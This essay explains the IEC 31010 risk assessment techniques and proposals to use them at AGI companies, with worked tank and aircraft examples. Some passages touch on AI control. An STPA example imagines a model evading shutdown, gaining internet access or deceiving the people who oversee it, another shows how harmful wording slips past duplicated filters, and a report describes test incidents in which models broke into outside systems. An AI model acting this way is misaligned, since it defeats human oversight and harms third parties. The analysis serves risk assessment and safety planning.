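# IEC 31010 risk assessment techniques and their proposed use at AGI companies

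## What IEC 31010 is and how its best-known techniques work

IEC 31010 (*Risk management – Risk assessment techniques*) is an international standard that consists mostly of a catalogue of 42 techniques for assessing risk, from brainstorming to game theory. Each entry is a short summary with references to fuller treatments. Most of the techniques come from engineering, but some come from finance, toxicology and food safety.

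The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which prepares standards for electrical and electronic technologies, publishes the standard jointly with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). IEC's technical committee 56, which covers dependability (the ability of a system to perform as required when required), drafted it with ISO's technical committee 262, which covers risk management. According to ISO's *Understanding risk with newly updated International Standard*, experts from both committees worked in a joint group led by Jean Cross.

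The standard grew out of a 1995 guide to the risk analysis of technological systems. According to IEC, the first edition of IEC 31010 partly replaced that guide in 2009. The second edition followed in June 2019. IEC's *Risk management* (2019) lists three main changes: the new edition gives more detail on how to plan, carry out and check the use of a technique, includes more techniques with a wider range of application, and no longer repeats concepts that ISO 31000 already covers. Of the 46 ISO members that voted on the new edition, 44 approved it.

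ISO 31000, the parent document of IEC 31010, sets out principles and a process for managing risk: establish the context, assess the risk, treat it, and monitor, consult and record throughout. IEC 31010 supplies methods for the assessment step. It gives guidance and leaves the choice of technique to the user. IEC's *Risk management* (2009) ruled out "certification, regulatory or contractual use". The 2019 edition's scope omits that sentence, and IEC now recommends formal techniques to organisations that must assess risk for compliance purposes. BSI, the British standards body, cautions that the list of techniques is not exhaustive and that the standard makes no recommendation about how well any technique works in a given circumstance.

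The 2019 edition remains current. A review of it closed on 3 September 2024, and the life-cycle entry for IEC (2019) shows no confirmation or revision since. A table of the ISO committee's projects in *ISO/TC 262（リスクマネジメント）規格開発動向* (2025), from the Japanese Standards Association (JSA), also lists no revision stage for it as of December 2025. IEC was still selling the edition in August 2026, and its catalogue entry (2019) gave 2027 as the stability date, until which the committee plans to leave the text unchanged. Meanwhile, an ISO working group is revising the related standard ISO 31000, and in November 2025 committee 56 reported, on the page of IEC (2025), that it was working on its separate, more detailed standards for fault trees and for failure modes and effects analysis.

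### The three steps of risk assessment

In the ISO 31000 process, risk assessment means identifying, analysing and evaluating risks. Identification establishes what can happen and why. Analysis examines the consequences, how likely they are, and the effect of any existing controls, which are measures that make an unwanted event less likely or less harmful. Evaluation compares the result with what the organisation has decided it can accept, to help it decide whether to do more. In practice, people repeat these steps several times because analysing one risk tends to reveal others.

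IEC defines likelihood broadly, as the "chance of something happening", which can be expressed in words or numbers and based on evidence or judgement. The term covers both probabilities, which are numbers between 0 and 1, and frequencies, such as 0.1 a year. Confusing the two is an easy way to get a fault tree wrong.

### The catalogue in Annex B

Annex B sorts the techniques into ten groups by purpose. The total of 42 depends slightly on how they are counted, since some entries cover two closely related techniques. The examples below draw on the short descriptions IEC publishes on its committee's website.

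| Purpose of the group | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Eliciting views from stakeholders and experts | 5 | Brainstorming; the Delphi technique |
| Identifying risk | 5 | Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA); scenario analysis |
| Determining sources, causes and drivers of risk | 2 | Ishikawa or "fishbone" analysis, in which a team sorts possible causes under human, technical and organisational headings |
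| Analysing controls | 3 | Bow-tie analysis; hazard analysis and critical control points, a food-safety method from NASA's space programme |
| Understanding consequences and likelihood | 10 | Fault trees and event trees; Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked events where each event's probability depends on those that feed into it |
| Analysing dependencies and interactions | 2 | Cross-impact analysis, which traces how the occurrence of one event changes the probability of others |
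| Providing a measure of risk | 3 | Value at risk, the loss that a portfolio will exceed only with a small stated probability |
| Evaluating the significance of risk | 5 | "As low as reasonably practicable", a test of whether it is reasonable to do more to reduce a risk |
| Selecting between options | 4 | Cost/benefit analysis; decision trees |
| Recording and reporting | 3 | Risk registers, which are running lists of risks and their treatment; the risk matrix |

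The 42 techniques do different jobs. Brainstorming is a way to run a meeting, a fault tree is a calculation, and "as low as reasonably practicable" is a criterion for when to stop reducing risk. An assessor would normally combine several, for example using interviews to collect concerns, a diagram to work out how an accident could unfold, and a register to keep track of the results.

### Fault tree, event tree and bow-tie

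An invented example shows how four of the best-known techniques fit together. A pump fills a tank with flammable liquid. An automatic trip should stop the pump if it keeps running after the tank is full.

A fault tree is a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to its causes, which are joined by AND and OR gates. The analyst writes the unwanted event, here an overflow, at the top. The tank overflows only if the pump runs on *and* the trip fails. The pump runs on if a valve sticks *or* an operator makes an error. Suppose plant records show 0.06 stuck valves and 0.04 operator errors a year, and tests show that the trip fails 1 in every 100 times it is needed.

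```
Tank overflows: 0.001 a year
└── AND
    ├── Pump runs on: 0.10 a year
    │   └── OR
    │       ├── Valve sticks: 0.06 a year
    │       └── Operator error: 0.04 a year
    └── Trip fails: 1 in 100
```

At the OR gate, the analyst adds the two yearly frequencies, which gives 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.10, or one run-on every ten years. At the AND gate, the analyst multiplies this frequency by a probability, which gives a new frequency of 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001, or one overflow in a thousand years. Multiplying two yearly frequencies would give a number with no useful meaning. If the analyst reads the two OR gate inputs as probabilities of at least one failure in a year, adding them slightly overstates the chance of a year with a run-on, which is exactly 0.0976, because both failures will happen in some years.

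A manager who can fund only one improvement can also use the tree to choose it. Every route to an overflow passes through the trip, so halving the trip's failure rate halves the overflows, to 0.0005 a year, while halving the rate of stuck valves reduces overflows only to 0.0007. This ranking holds even if the inputs are all somewhat too high or all somewhat too low.

The multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent, meaning that the trip fails for reasons unrelated to why the pump ran on. Suppose instead that one run-on in ten comes from an electrical fault that also disables the trip. Those cases alone produce 0.10 × 0.1 = 0.01 overflows a year. The remaining run-ons add 0.0009, so the total is about eleven times the original answer. The analyst can't detect the shared cause from the first calculation, and has to know or guess that it exists and then draw it into the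 tree.

An event tree is a diagram that works forward from a starting event through the success or failure of each safeguard. It may also branch on circumstances such as whether a spill catches fire. In a tree that starts with the overflow, ignition follows in 1 case in 10, and the sprinklers fail in 1 fire in 5.

| Ignition | Sprinklers | Outcome | Frequency a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Not needed | Spill, no fire | 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009 |
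| Yes | Work | Fire under control | 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.00008 |
| Yes | Fail | Uncontrolled fire | 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.00002 |

The three outcomes add up to the 0.001 that entered the tree, which is a check that no branch is missing. Each figure along a branch is conditional on the events before it. The 1 in 5 must therefore describe how sprinklers perform in a fire at this tank, and a failure rate from routine tests might be much too low.

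The calculated frequency of an uncontrolled fire is one in 50,000 years, which is too rare to measure directly from any plant's records. The main attraction of both kinds of tree is that they break such a question into smaller ones, about valves, trips and sprinklers, on which a plant may well have data. However, any weakness in the parts, or in how the analyst joined them, affects the answer. If the true failure rate of the trip lies anywhere between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10, the frequency of uncontrolled fires lies anywhere between one in 500,000 years and one in 5,000. Monte Carlo simulation, another technique in the catalogue, handles this by drawing many random values for the uncertain inputs and repeating the calculation for each draw, which gives the analyst a range of possible results instead of a single figure. The range still depends on the assumptions about the inputs, and it will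 not account for a shared cause that is missing from the tree.

A bow-tie diagram shows the causes of an unwanted event on the left, its consequences on the right, and controls on both sides. For the tank, it is roughly the fault tree and the event tree joined at the overflow. On the left, regular valve inspection sits on the path from the stuck valve, and a filling checklist sits on the path from operator error. The trip sits across both paths, just before the overflow. On the right, a ban on ignition sources near the tank sits between the spill and a fire, and the sprinklers sit between a fire and an uncontrolled fire.

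The layout makes it easy to see which events each control affects. The trip lowers the frequency of everything to its right. Better sprinklers could help with the fires but would not reduce the 0.001 overflows a year. Even someone who has never read a fault tree can also quickly spot a long path with only one control.

IEC calls the bow-tie a simplified representation of a fault tree and an event tree, and notes that teams more often draw it directly in a workshop than build it from the trees. This probably explains much of its popularity, but also its main limitation. A bow-tie drawn in a workshop may have no gates and no numbers. It then shows that a control exists on a path, but not whether the control works 99 times in 100 or only half the time, or whether one electrical fault could disable two controls at once.

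### FMEA and the risk priority number

Someone has to think of the overflow before the team can draw any of the three diagrams. Failure modes and effects analysis starts from the parts of a system instead. The team lists how each part can fail, why, and with what effect, both on the part's immediate surroundings and on the system as a whole. The technique covers hardware, software and human procedures.

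Many teams then rank the rows with a risk priority number. They rate each failure for severity, occurrence (how often it happens) and detection (how hard it is to notice in time), commonly from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst. The risk priority number is the product of the three ratings. Here is the row for the tank's trip, with a second row for the display that shows the operator how full the tank is.

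| Part | How it fails | Cause | Local effect | Effect on the system | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip | Does not stop the pump | Dirt on the level sensor | Pump has no automatic stop | Tank overflows if the pump runs on | 9 | 2 | 5 | 90 |
| Level display | Reads slightly high | Calibration drifts | Operator stops filling early | Tank holds less than planned | 3 | 5 | 6 | 90 |

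Both rows score 90 (9 × 2 × 5 and 3 × 5 × 6), so ranking by score alone gives a possible fire the same priority as a slightly underfilled tank. If a technician then makes the trip's failure a little easier to notice, lowering its detection rating from 5 to 4, its score falls to 72 and the display ranks as the more urgent problem.

The ratings are ranks, but multiplying them treats them as quantities. A severity of 9 is worse than a severity of 3, but not necessarily three times as bad. Suppose severity 9 stands for a loss of $10 million and severity 3 for $10,000, while occurrence 2 means once in 1,000 years and occurrence 5 means once in ten. Leaving detection aside, the expected loss is then $10,000 a year for the trip and $1,000 a year for the display, even though their scores are equal. If the same ratings stood for other values, the display could have the larger expected loss. Ties between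 quite different failures are also common, because three ratings from 1 to 10 allow 1,000 combinations but only 120 different products.

Despite these problems, the table's columns on causes and effects are useful without any score. A team can read the severity column first and look at the risk priority number afterwards, or skip the number. According to IEC's summary, the 2018 edition of the separate FMEA standard added other ways of calculating the number and a method that uses a criticality matrix.

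FMEA also considers failures one at a time, a limit that no scoring rule can fix. A failed trip does no harm if the pump stops as it should. The overflow happens only when both fail, which the AND gate in the fault tree represents. This is a good reason to use FMEA and fault tree analysis together.

IEC 31010 also includes the Delphi technique, in which experts give estimates in repeated rounds and see each other's anonymous answers and reasons before revising. In scenario analysis, a team develops several possible futures and examines each for the risks it brings. A risk matrix is a table that ranks risks by their consequence and likelihood ratings, and it can produce the same kind of false tie as the risk priority number.

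IEC expects users to adapt and combine the techniques well outside the industries that produced them, although it considers them most useful where complexity is moderate and some information is available. In 2023, Leonie Koessler and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, used the catalogue as the starting point for a review of techniques that AGI companies could use to assess catastrophic risks, meaning risks of widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths. AGI companies are those whose stated goal is to build AI that matches or exceeds humans on a wide variety of cognitive tasks.

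## The case for using the techniques at AGI companies

Finance, aviation and the nuclear industry have long assessed risk, and much of what they know is in published standards and textbooks. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) argue that AGI companies should take the easy step of learning from it. They expect professional risk managers to find the techniques obvious, but want to make sure that AGI companies know what other industries already do.

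The case for using the techniques is that the stakes are high and some of the techniques take very little effort to try. In 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. People who believe that have little excuse for assessing risk less carefully than an airline does. A team can draw a fishbone or bow-tie diagram in a workshop, and finding one missing control would justify several workshops in which the team found none. This argument doesn't require the techniques to predict a catastrophe. Koessler and Schuett say the techniques will not be sufficient, and want companies to use them alongside methods made for AI, such as tests of whether a model has dangerous capabilities.

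Koessler and Schuett warn that running a risk assessment may be easier and cheaper than acting on its results, and that unskilled users may come away with a false sense of security. They suggest bringing in experienced risk analysts and setting up procedures that tie the results to decisions. They do not say how much risk a company should accept, which a company must decide before it can finish the evaluation step.

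The paper cites a 2023 survey as evidence that experts want such assessments. Schuett led the survey, which covered 51 people from AGI companies, academia and civil society. Of these, 98% somewhat or strongly agreed that AGI companies should assess risks before deploying a model, and 94% that they should do so before training one. The training figure is more interesting because companies had until then concentrated on assessment before deployment. The results support risk assessment in general, but they aren't evidence for any particular technique.

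### Ten techniques out of more than 100

To the IEC 31010 catalogue, Koessler and Schuett added techniques from finance, aviation, the nuclear industry and biological laboratories. They read textbooks and the guidelines of international agencies, and consulted risk management experts. This gave them more than 100 techniques, though IEC 31010 already contained most of the popular ones. They then excluded techniques on four grounds:

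- **The technique covers only risks to the organisation itself.** Business impact analysis, which helps a company plan for interruptions to its critical processes, falls here.
- **It neglects rare events with very large consequences.** Value at risk has this fault, and is limited to financial losses as well.
- **It aims to make people reliable at routine tasks.** Human reliability analysis, which estimates how often people make errors at each step of an activity, is the main example.
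- **Engineers developed it to assess the reliability of hardware.** Koessler and Schuett exclude many of these techniques, but would reconsider them if, for instance, companies used one AI system to keep another in check.

Among the remaining techniques, they favoured those that can handle complex interactions between events, combine the views of people with different knowledge, and clarify how things may develop. They preferred qualitative techniques because there is no track record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate how often they happen. They still think companies should at least try to quantify the risks, since numbers make concerns more concrete and easier to compare. Where several techniques were very similar, they kept one. They also added STPA, which is not listed in IEC 31010 and looks for hazards in the way a system is controlled.

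| Grade | Technique | Proposed use | Limits the authors give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly recommended | Risk typologies and taxonomies | Sort known risks into categories and look for gaps | Slow to build and rarely complete |
| Strongly recommended | Delphi technique | Estimate the likelihood of key risks before a major decision | Experts struggle with unprecedented events; can take months |
| Strongly recommended | Risk matrix | Decide which risks to treat first | Needs value judgements; ratings depend on how finely the team divides the risks |
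| Recommended | Scenario analysis | Prepare for several possible futures and emergencies | Little evidence that the scenarios occur |
| Recommended | Fishbone method | Trace the sources of a dangerous capability | Misses feedback loops and any category the team forgets |
| Recommended | Causal mapping | Draw how events influence one another, for example in a race between companies | Hard to facilitate; normally gives no likelihoods |
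| Recommended | Bow-tie analysis | Examine the controls around an unwanted event | Ignores interactions between causes, consequences and controls |
| Encouraged | Cross-impact analysis | Estimate how each event would change the likelihood of others | Complicated and slow; the authors found no studies of its accuracy |
| Encouraged | STPA | Examine whether a company can keep control of a powerful model | Complex; no standard way to apply it |
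| Encouraged | Checklists | Screen frequent decisions, such as whether to publish research | Employees may fill them in superficially; can miss unforeseen risks |

The grades seem to reflect effort as well as usefulness. Cross-impact analysis and STPA are the most demanding techniques on the list, and Koessler and Schuett advise companies to start with bow-ties and move to STPA for complex issues. Taxonomies are an exception, since they can also take a lot of work. One that Google DeepMind researchers made for language models had 23 authors. Their grade is justified because other techniques reuse the categories, and because a good grid of categories can reveal gaps in existing research. Another group at Google DeepMind crossed three technical sources of misaligned goals with two paths to existential catastrophe, and found no worked-out scenario in the literature for two of the six combinations.

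There is no set time for a company to use any of the techniques. Koessler and Schuett want companies to apply several to the same decision, partly because the output of one can be used in the next. For example, a taxonomy might suggest the categories for a fishbone diagram, and a Delphi exercise might provide the likelihoods for a risk matrix.

### Scenario analysis

A team doing scenario analysis first picks an issue, such as how the market for advanced AI will develop over the next two years. It then identifies the driving forces, meaning the events or trends most likely to shape the outcome. In a common version, the team takes the two most important forces and gives each two possible states, which makes four scenarios. The table below uses two forces that Koessler and Schuett mention, regulation and the open release of models, but the risks in the cells are invented.

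| | Strict regulation | Light regulation |
|---|---|---|
| **Rivals publish their models for anyone to download** | Developers move to countries with weaker rules | Users remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the model |
| **Rivals keep their models closed** | A few approved companies gain great power | Companies cut testing short to release first |

The team writes a story of how each scenario could happen and discusses which risks it would create or worsen. It can then plan a response and watch for events that fit one of the stories. A company can run the same exercise for emergencies. Participants list worst cases, such as the theft or leak of a model, work out the harm that might follow, and draft a response plan.

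Using only two forces keeps the work manageable, but each further force with two states doubles the number of scenarios, so five forces would give 32. A team therefore has to leave out most forces, and the technique doesn't specify which to keep. The result depends heavily on who takes part. Koessler and Schuett treat the scenarios as a way to prepare and caution against reading them as predictions. This seems right, because a company can rehearse its response to a leaked model without knowing how likely a leak is.

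### The Delphi technique

Koessler and Schuett propose that a company about to release a model use a Delphi exercise to assess whether the release will push its rivals to hurry. The company writes questions with definite answers, such as how likely a given rival is to release a similar model within six months. It sends them to experts, from a handful to more than a hundred, who first answer independently. The company then shares the answers anonymously and has the experts revise them, repeating this until they agree or stop changing their minds, typically after two to four rounds.

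The company can also ask how the probabilities would change if it waited. In a hypothetical case, experts might estimate a 60% chance that a rival would release quickly if the company launched immediately, and a 35% chance if it waited three months. Managers could then weigh that reduction against the drawbacks of waiting. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI similarly consulted professional forecasters, who predicted that a delay would reduce competitive pressure.

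Koessler and Schuett also suggest using Delphi before training a model. The company would give experts the model's design, the planned data and computing power, and the known capabilities of similar models, then ask which dangerous capabilities might emerge. Outside experts may need confidential information, and some will refuse to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

### Evidence on Delphi's accuracy

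The evidence for Delphi is fairly good for short-term forecasts and questions with known numerical answers. In *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), Rowe and Wright compared the results of earlier experiments. Delphi groups did better than a simple average of individual judgements in 12 studies, worse in two and equally well in two. They did better than ordinary group discussion in five studies, worse in one and equally well in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured procedures, and warned that the laboratory versions differ from the original design, for instance in how expert the participants are. A company therefore has good reason to choose Delphi over a meeting, but less reason to choose it over another structured method.

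There is less long-term evidence. Koessler and Schuett found only one study, which followed forecasts about the mental health profession in the United States for 30 years. Participants correctly predicted whether 14 of 18 scenarios would occur, and their timing for those 14 was accurate to within about one to five years. Someone tossing a coin for each scenario would do that well less than 2% of the time. But chance is a weak baseline. If most of the scenarios described trends already under way, a person who answered "yes" to everything might have scored just as highly.

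A second 30-year check adds to this worry. In *A 30-year retrospective case analysis in the Delphi of cognitive rehabilitation therapy*, Finley and Parente (2019) checked the forecasts from a 1987 exercise in which 50 professionals judged 31 scenarios. The forecasts of whether each scenario would occur were about 80% accurate, but significantly more of the errors were predictions of events that never happened. The assessment was not independent, because Parente had run the original exercise.

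Japan has by far the largest record, as its government has run Delphi surveys on science and technology about every five years since 1971. *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) reports that around 70% of the topics in the first five surveys had come about at least partly, most of them only partly. *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) found that the share fully realised some 20 years after each survey was 28% for the first and 10% for the fifth. The assessors did not compare the predicted years with the actual ones, so the 70% measures whether experts named plausible developments and is a poor guide to whether they could predict when those would happen.

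Some exercises went worse. In *Should we trust the oracle?*, Kreling describes a 1969 Delphi forecast whose predictions were too optimistic. When researchers went back to the contributors, many had become thoroughly disillusioned with the project.

Shortly before the announcement of Dolly the sheep in February 1997, experts in the Japanese surveys estimated that scientists would first clone livestock from body cells in 2015. Yokoo attributes such errors to the Delphi method itself, which pulls opinions towards the middle and can hide the views of a far-sighted minority. In an assessment of catastrophic risk, that minority may be the people worth hearing, so a company that uses Delphi should read the outlying answers and the reasons for them, as well as report the median.

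None of these studies tested whether experts can estimate the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened. Koessler and Schuett advise against taking Delphi results at face value. Their example of rivals' reactions fits the evidence better because it concerns a fairly ordinary event within months.

### The risk matrix, with vulnerability in place of likelihood

To make a risk matrix, a company defines a scale for consequences and another for likelihood, usually with three to five levels each, and states the period that the likelihood covers. It then assigns a priority to each combination of consequence and likelihood, and can add rules such as always treating risks of the highest priority. Koessler and Schuett suggest adding a "global" level above "catastrophic" and giving consequences more weight than likelihood. A global risk of medium likelihood might then get the highest priority,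 while a "major" risk would get the second-highest even at the highest likelihood.

They concede that estimates of the likelihood of an AI catastrophe may be highly speculative. As an alternative, they propose rating vulnerability, which depends mainly on whether controls exist and work. The small matrix below is an example, with invented priorities from 1 (most urgent) to 4.

| Consequence | Low vulnerability | Medium vulnerability | High vulnerability |
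|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Catastrophic | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Major | 4 | 3 | 2 |

For example, a company may rate as global the risk that terrorists use its model to help them start a pandemic. Although it cannot know how many people will try, it can find out whether its testers get past the model's safeguards and whether its staff notice. If the testers usually succeed unnoticed, vulnerability is high and the priority is 1. If better controls later stop nearly all of them, the company can lower the priority to 2.

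Koessler and Schuett describe risk as a threat that meets a vulnerability, but this matrix leaves out how often the threat occurs. Two equally exposed systems with the same potential consequences get the same priority, even if attackers target one every day and the other once in a century. The method therefore suits threats that the company expects to face sooner or later.

Some problems remain whichever scale a company uses. Someone has to decide how many deaths are as bad as, say, lasting environmental damage. The ratings also depend on how finely the team divides a risk. If it splits a risk with a 4% yearly likelihood into four sources of 1% each, all four may drop to a lower row of the scale although nothing has become safer. Koessler and Schuett therefore ask teams to keep the level of detail consistent. The priorities, like FMEA ratings, are only ranks, so two risks at one level do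 not add up to one risk at the next.

To rate vulnerability, a company needs a clear view of its controls, which bow-tie analysis can provide. Koessler and Schuett would apply it to unwanted actions by a model and to misuse by people. They like the technique because it is quick and easy to explain to managers or auditors. However, it often records what a team already knows. The company must also protect some of the diagrams, because they would show an attacker where the controls are weak.

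### The excluded techniques

Koessler and Schuett did not include FMEA, fault trees or event trees among their ten selected techniques. They class these three as traditional techniques for hardware reliability and think they may be too simple for AI catastrophes, which involve interacting technical, economic and political events. They also say the three overlap with techniques they did select.

The complexity objection applies just as much to two techniques that Koessler and Schuett recommend. They describe the fishbone method as, in a sense, a special type of fault tree, and the bow-tie as a fault tree and an event tree combined, and they admit that both are simplistic. Both still have advantages in a workshop, because a fishbone diagram prompts people with categories and a bow-tie draws attention to controls and their upkeep. But a company that uses the bow-tie instead of fault and event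 trees keeps the simple causal chains and may lose the AND gates. Koessler and Schuett acknowledge that variations of the trees may be very useful.

They leave out Bayesian networks because they consider cross-impact analysis similar and better at handling complex interactions. In cross-impact analysis, experts estimate the probability of each event on its own and then given each of the other events, so ten events require 100 estimates. This format allows two events to influence each other, which a standard Bayesian network does not. However, it only treats events in pairs. In the tank example, experts could estimate the probability of an overflow if the pump runs on, and the probability if the trip has failed, but not the probability if both happen. A Bayesian network can include that last probability, so in this respect it can represent more complex interactions.

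Koessler and Schuett's exclusion of Monte Carlo simulation is the hardest to defend. They reject it because it neglects rare events, but they acknowledge that cross-impact analysis usually relies on it and has the same weakness. Their other reason, that cross-impact analysis already includes Monte Carlo simulation, is at least consistent.

The weakness depends on how an analyst uses the simulation. If an event has a probability of 1 in 100,000 and the computer simulates 10,000 possible futures, there is about a 90% chance that the event never appears. With a million futures, it will almost certainly appear, roughly ten times. If the analyst instead uses random draws only for the uncertain inputs of a fault tree, every draw produces a frequency for the rare event, so the simulation cannot miss it.

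In 2023 Koessler and Schuett excluded human-reliability techniques because they saw no routine task at AGI companies that could lead to catastrophe if an employee did it wrong. They said to reconsider the techniques if this changed, for example if employees had to oversee a dangerous AI system. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four incidents in which misconfigured tests let its models break into real organisations' systems, and found fault with both the set-up and the models' behaviour. None was a catastrophe, so the condition for reconsidering the techniques is not clearly met, but the incidents are relevant because preparing such tests is now regular work in which a human mistake can harm outsiders.

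## The case against a direct transfer

Koessler and Schuett set fault trees aside partly because they thought them too simple for AI catastrophes. Other critics have the same doubt about most of the older techniques, because accidents in complex systems often come from interactions between parts that are all working properly. IEC itself is cautious about using the catalogue on very novel problems. Some critics also worry that AI companies would trust the results too much.

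### Complexity

Fault trees, event trees and FMEA all break a system or an accident into parts, so an analyst can study each part and then combine the results. Leveson and Thomas (2018) argue in *STPA Handbook* that this works only if the parts operate independently, behave the same alone as they do together, and have no feedback loops, and if the analyst can examine their interactions two at a time. They accept that older electromechanical equipment came close enough to meeting these conditions, but say that software has made many systems too complex for the approach.

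The electrical fault in the tank example violates the first condition. It disables the trip in a tenth of run-ons, which raises overflows from 0.001 to 0.0109 a year and uncontrolled fires from once in 50,000 years to about once in 4,600. It also changes which improvement is worth buying. If the failures were independent, a trip ten times as reliable would prevent 90% of overflows. With the shared fault, it prevents only about 7%, because the fault disables the better trip too. Even a fault that caused only 1 run-on in 100 would nearly double the original overflow frequency.

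Leveson and Thomas describe a real case of this kind. A manufacturer of aircraft batteries had calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. The aircraft had valves and fans to remove smoke, but the battery malfunction also cut their power.

A fault tree is even harder to draw for an accident in which no part fails. When the Mars Polar Lander unfolded its legs, their sensors produced false signals. This was normal for the sensors, but the software's requirements did not include it, so the software treated the signals as a landing and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface. An FMEA that lists how each part can fail has no obvious row for this kind of accident.

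Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, adds that FMEA and fault trees assume random failures, whose rates engineers can measure. Software failures are systematic, so the same flaw causes the same failure whenever the conditions recur, until someone changes the design. Machine learning makes this problem worse because developers design how a model learns but not what it learns.

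Suppose a filter lets through 1 in 100 harmful requests to a model. Adding a second copy does not reduce this to 1 in 10,000, because any wording that gets past the first copy also gets past the second. An attacker who finds such wording can use it every time. A company can still estimate how likely someone is to find it within a month, but the estimate will be a judgement rather than a measured failure rate.

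### How STPA works

STPA, or system-theoretic process analysis, treats safety as a control problem. The analyst asks how people and machines keep a process within safe limits, and how they could fail to do so even if every part works. Leveson and Thomas explain it using the example of an aircraft's automatic brakes.

| Step | What the analyst does | Aircraft brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Losses | List the outcomes to avoid | Deaths, injuries or damage to the aircraft |
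| Hazards | List states of the whole system that could lead to a loss in the worst conditions | The aircraft slows down too little after landing |
| Control structure | Draw who or what commands each process, and what feedback they receive | Pilots switch the brake controller on or off; the controller commands the brakes; sensors report wheel speed and whether the aircraft has touched down |
| Unsafe control actions | Find the circumstances in which each command, or its absence, creates a hazard | The controller sends no brake command during landing |
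| Causes | Work backward to explain each unsafe action, and why a correct command might have no effect | The controller registers the aircraft as already stopped |

To find unsafe control actions, the analyst checks four possibilities for every command. The controller may fail to give it, give it when it is dangerous, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop it too soon or continue it for too long. For the brakes, examples of the last three are braking during take-off, braking too late after touchdown, and releasing the brakes before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed.

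Only the last step goes beyond part failures, to errors that can occur while every part is working. Wheel speed can briefly read zero while the anti-skid system is working, so the controller may register a moving aircraft as stopped. On a wet runway, the wheels may slide instead of turning, and the controller may register the aircraft as still in the air.

A similar problem contributed to an accident in Moscow in 2012. After a soft landing in a crosswind, the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate, so the thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft by redirecting its engines' thrust, would not deploy. The pilots assumed the reversers would deploy as usual and increased engine power to stop sooner. This pushed the aircraft forward, and it hit a highway embankment.

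Koessler and Schuett suggest how a company could use STPA before training a powerful model. The loss would be the model escaping human control, and the hazards would include the model avoiding shutdown or gaining internet access. Engineers, managers and automated systems would be the controllers, and tests during training would provide feedback. The analyst would ask, for example, whether the model could deceive the people who decide when to shut it down. Koessler and Schuett think STPA is probably more useful for controlling AI systems than for giving them the right goals.

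### Whether STPA is better

Koessler and Schuett report that Khlaaf and Roel Dobbe, who wrote for *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, had already argued that STPA suits AI better than older techniques. Leveson and Thomas go further, saying that in all the evaluations they know of, STPA found every accident scenario that the traditional techniques found and many more, at lower cost.

That claim comes from the technique's developers, and others dispute it. Koessler and Schuett cite a textbook according to which STPA may find different causes rather than simply adding to the list. STPA also depends on the analyst. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) presents a more formal way to do the last step, partly because newcomers may get stuck and partly to help reviewers find gaps. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) found that STPA could identify causes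 that unstructured methods may miss. This supports using a systematic method but doesn't show that STPA is better than other systematic methods.

STPA is also limited by design because it is a worst-case method. The analyst records an unsafe action even if a safeguard exists, without considering how likely the action is. A company could end up with hundreds of possible causes and would still need a risk matrix, a Delphi exercise or some other way to decide which to deal with first.

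The complexity objection is therefore a good reason to add STPA, but a weaker reason to drop the rest of the catalogue. IEC's list includes causal mapping and cross-impact analysis, which are designed to analyse interactions, and IEC acknowledges that people cannot always tabulate risk as a set of events with consequences and likelihoods. The objection applies most strongly when a team multiplies failure rates for an AI system's safeguards without evidence that the safeguards fail independently. It matters less when a team draws a bow-tie to check whether a path has any safeguards.

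### Novelty

According to clause 5 of the standard, an organisation that faces a familiar and well-understood risk can usually follow its existing rules. IEC warns that conventional techniques "might not be useful or meaningful" for very novel or complex issues, where uncertainty is high and there is little experience, or for issues on which stakeholders strongly disagree. It therefore considers the techniques most useful between these two extremes.

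An AI catastrophe fits IEC's description of a very novel issue almost exactly, because it has never happened and experts disagree sharply about how likely it is. Koessler and Schuett add that it will most likely not happen more than once.

Koessler and Schuett nevertheless quote the same passage to support their advice that companies use several techniques and consult people with different views. IEC says only that using several techniques might provide a "partial understanding", after which people would have to make a judgement that takes account of their values and the views of stakeholders. Koessler and Schuett present this as a recommendation and leave out the warning about conventional techniques.

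Using several techniques helps if each one catches what the others miss. Suppose three techniques each have an even chance of missing a particular danger. If the misses are independent, all three will miss it 1 time in 8. But the misses may share a cause, like the shared fault in the tank. If the same staff use all three techniques, and each technique misses the danger mainly because the staff have never thought of it, the chance that all three miss it stays close to 1 in 2.

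Using several techniques is still better than using one, but it does not resolve the problem IEC warns about. Koessler and Schuett's suggestion to use the output of one technique in the next can make that problem worse, because a category missing from a taxonomy may then also be missing from the fishbone diagram. Bringing in different people would probably help more than drawing another diagram.

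Some AI risks are less novel than others. Security teams already have experience with stolen files and with users who get around access controls. A company can use that experience, and test its own controls, when it assesses how someone might steal a model. Nobody has comparable experience of an AI system taking control from humans, so a company could reasonably trust a fault tree for theft more than one for a takeover. Koessler and Schuett similarly suggest assessing the sources of catastrophic risk when the catastrophe itself is too hard to evaluate.

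Experience with AI can also go out of date quickly. In *Risk and Reliability Evaluation of Future Industrial Automation Systems*, Morozov, Fabarisov and colleagues reviewed 92 papers on risk assessment for modern automated factories, and they call the reliability analysis of AI "an entirely open question". Engineers traditionally assess a production system once, before it starts operating. Morozov and colleagues say that where software controls the whole process, engineers need to repeat the analysis before every update. An AI company that keeps changing its models would also have to repeat its assessments.

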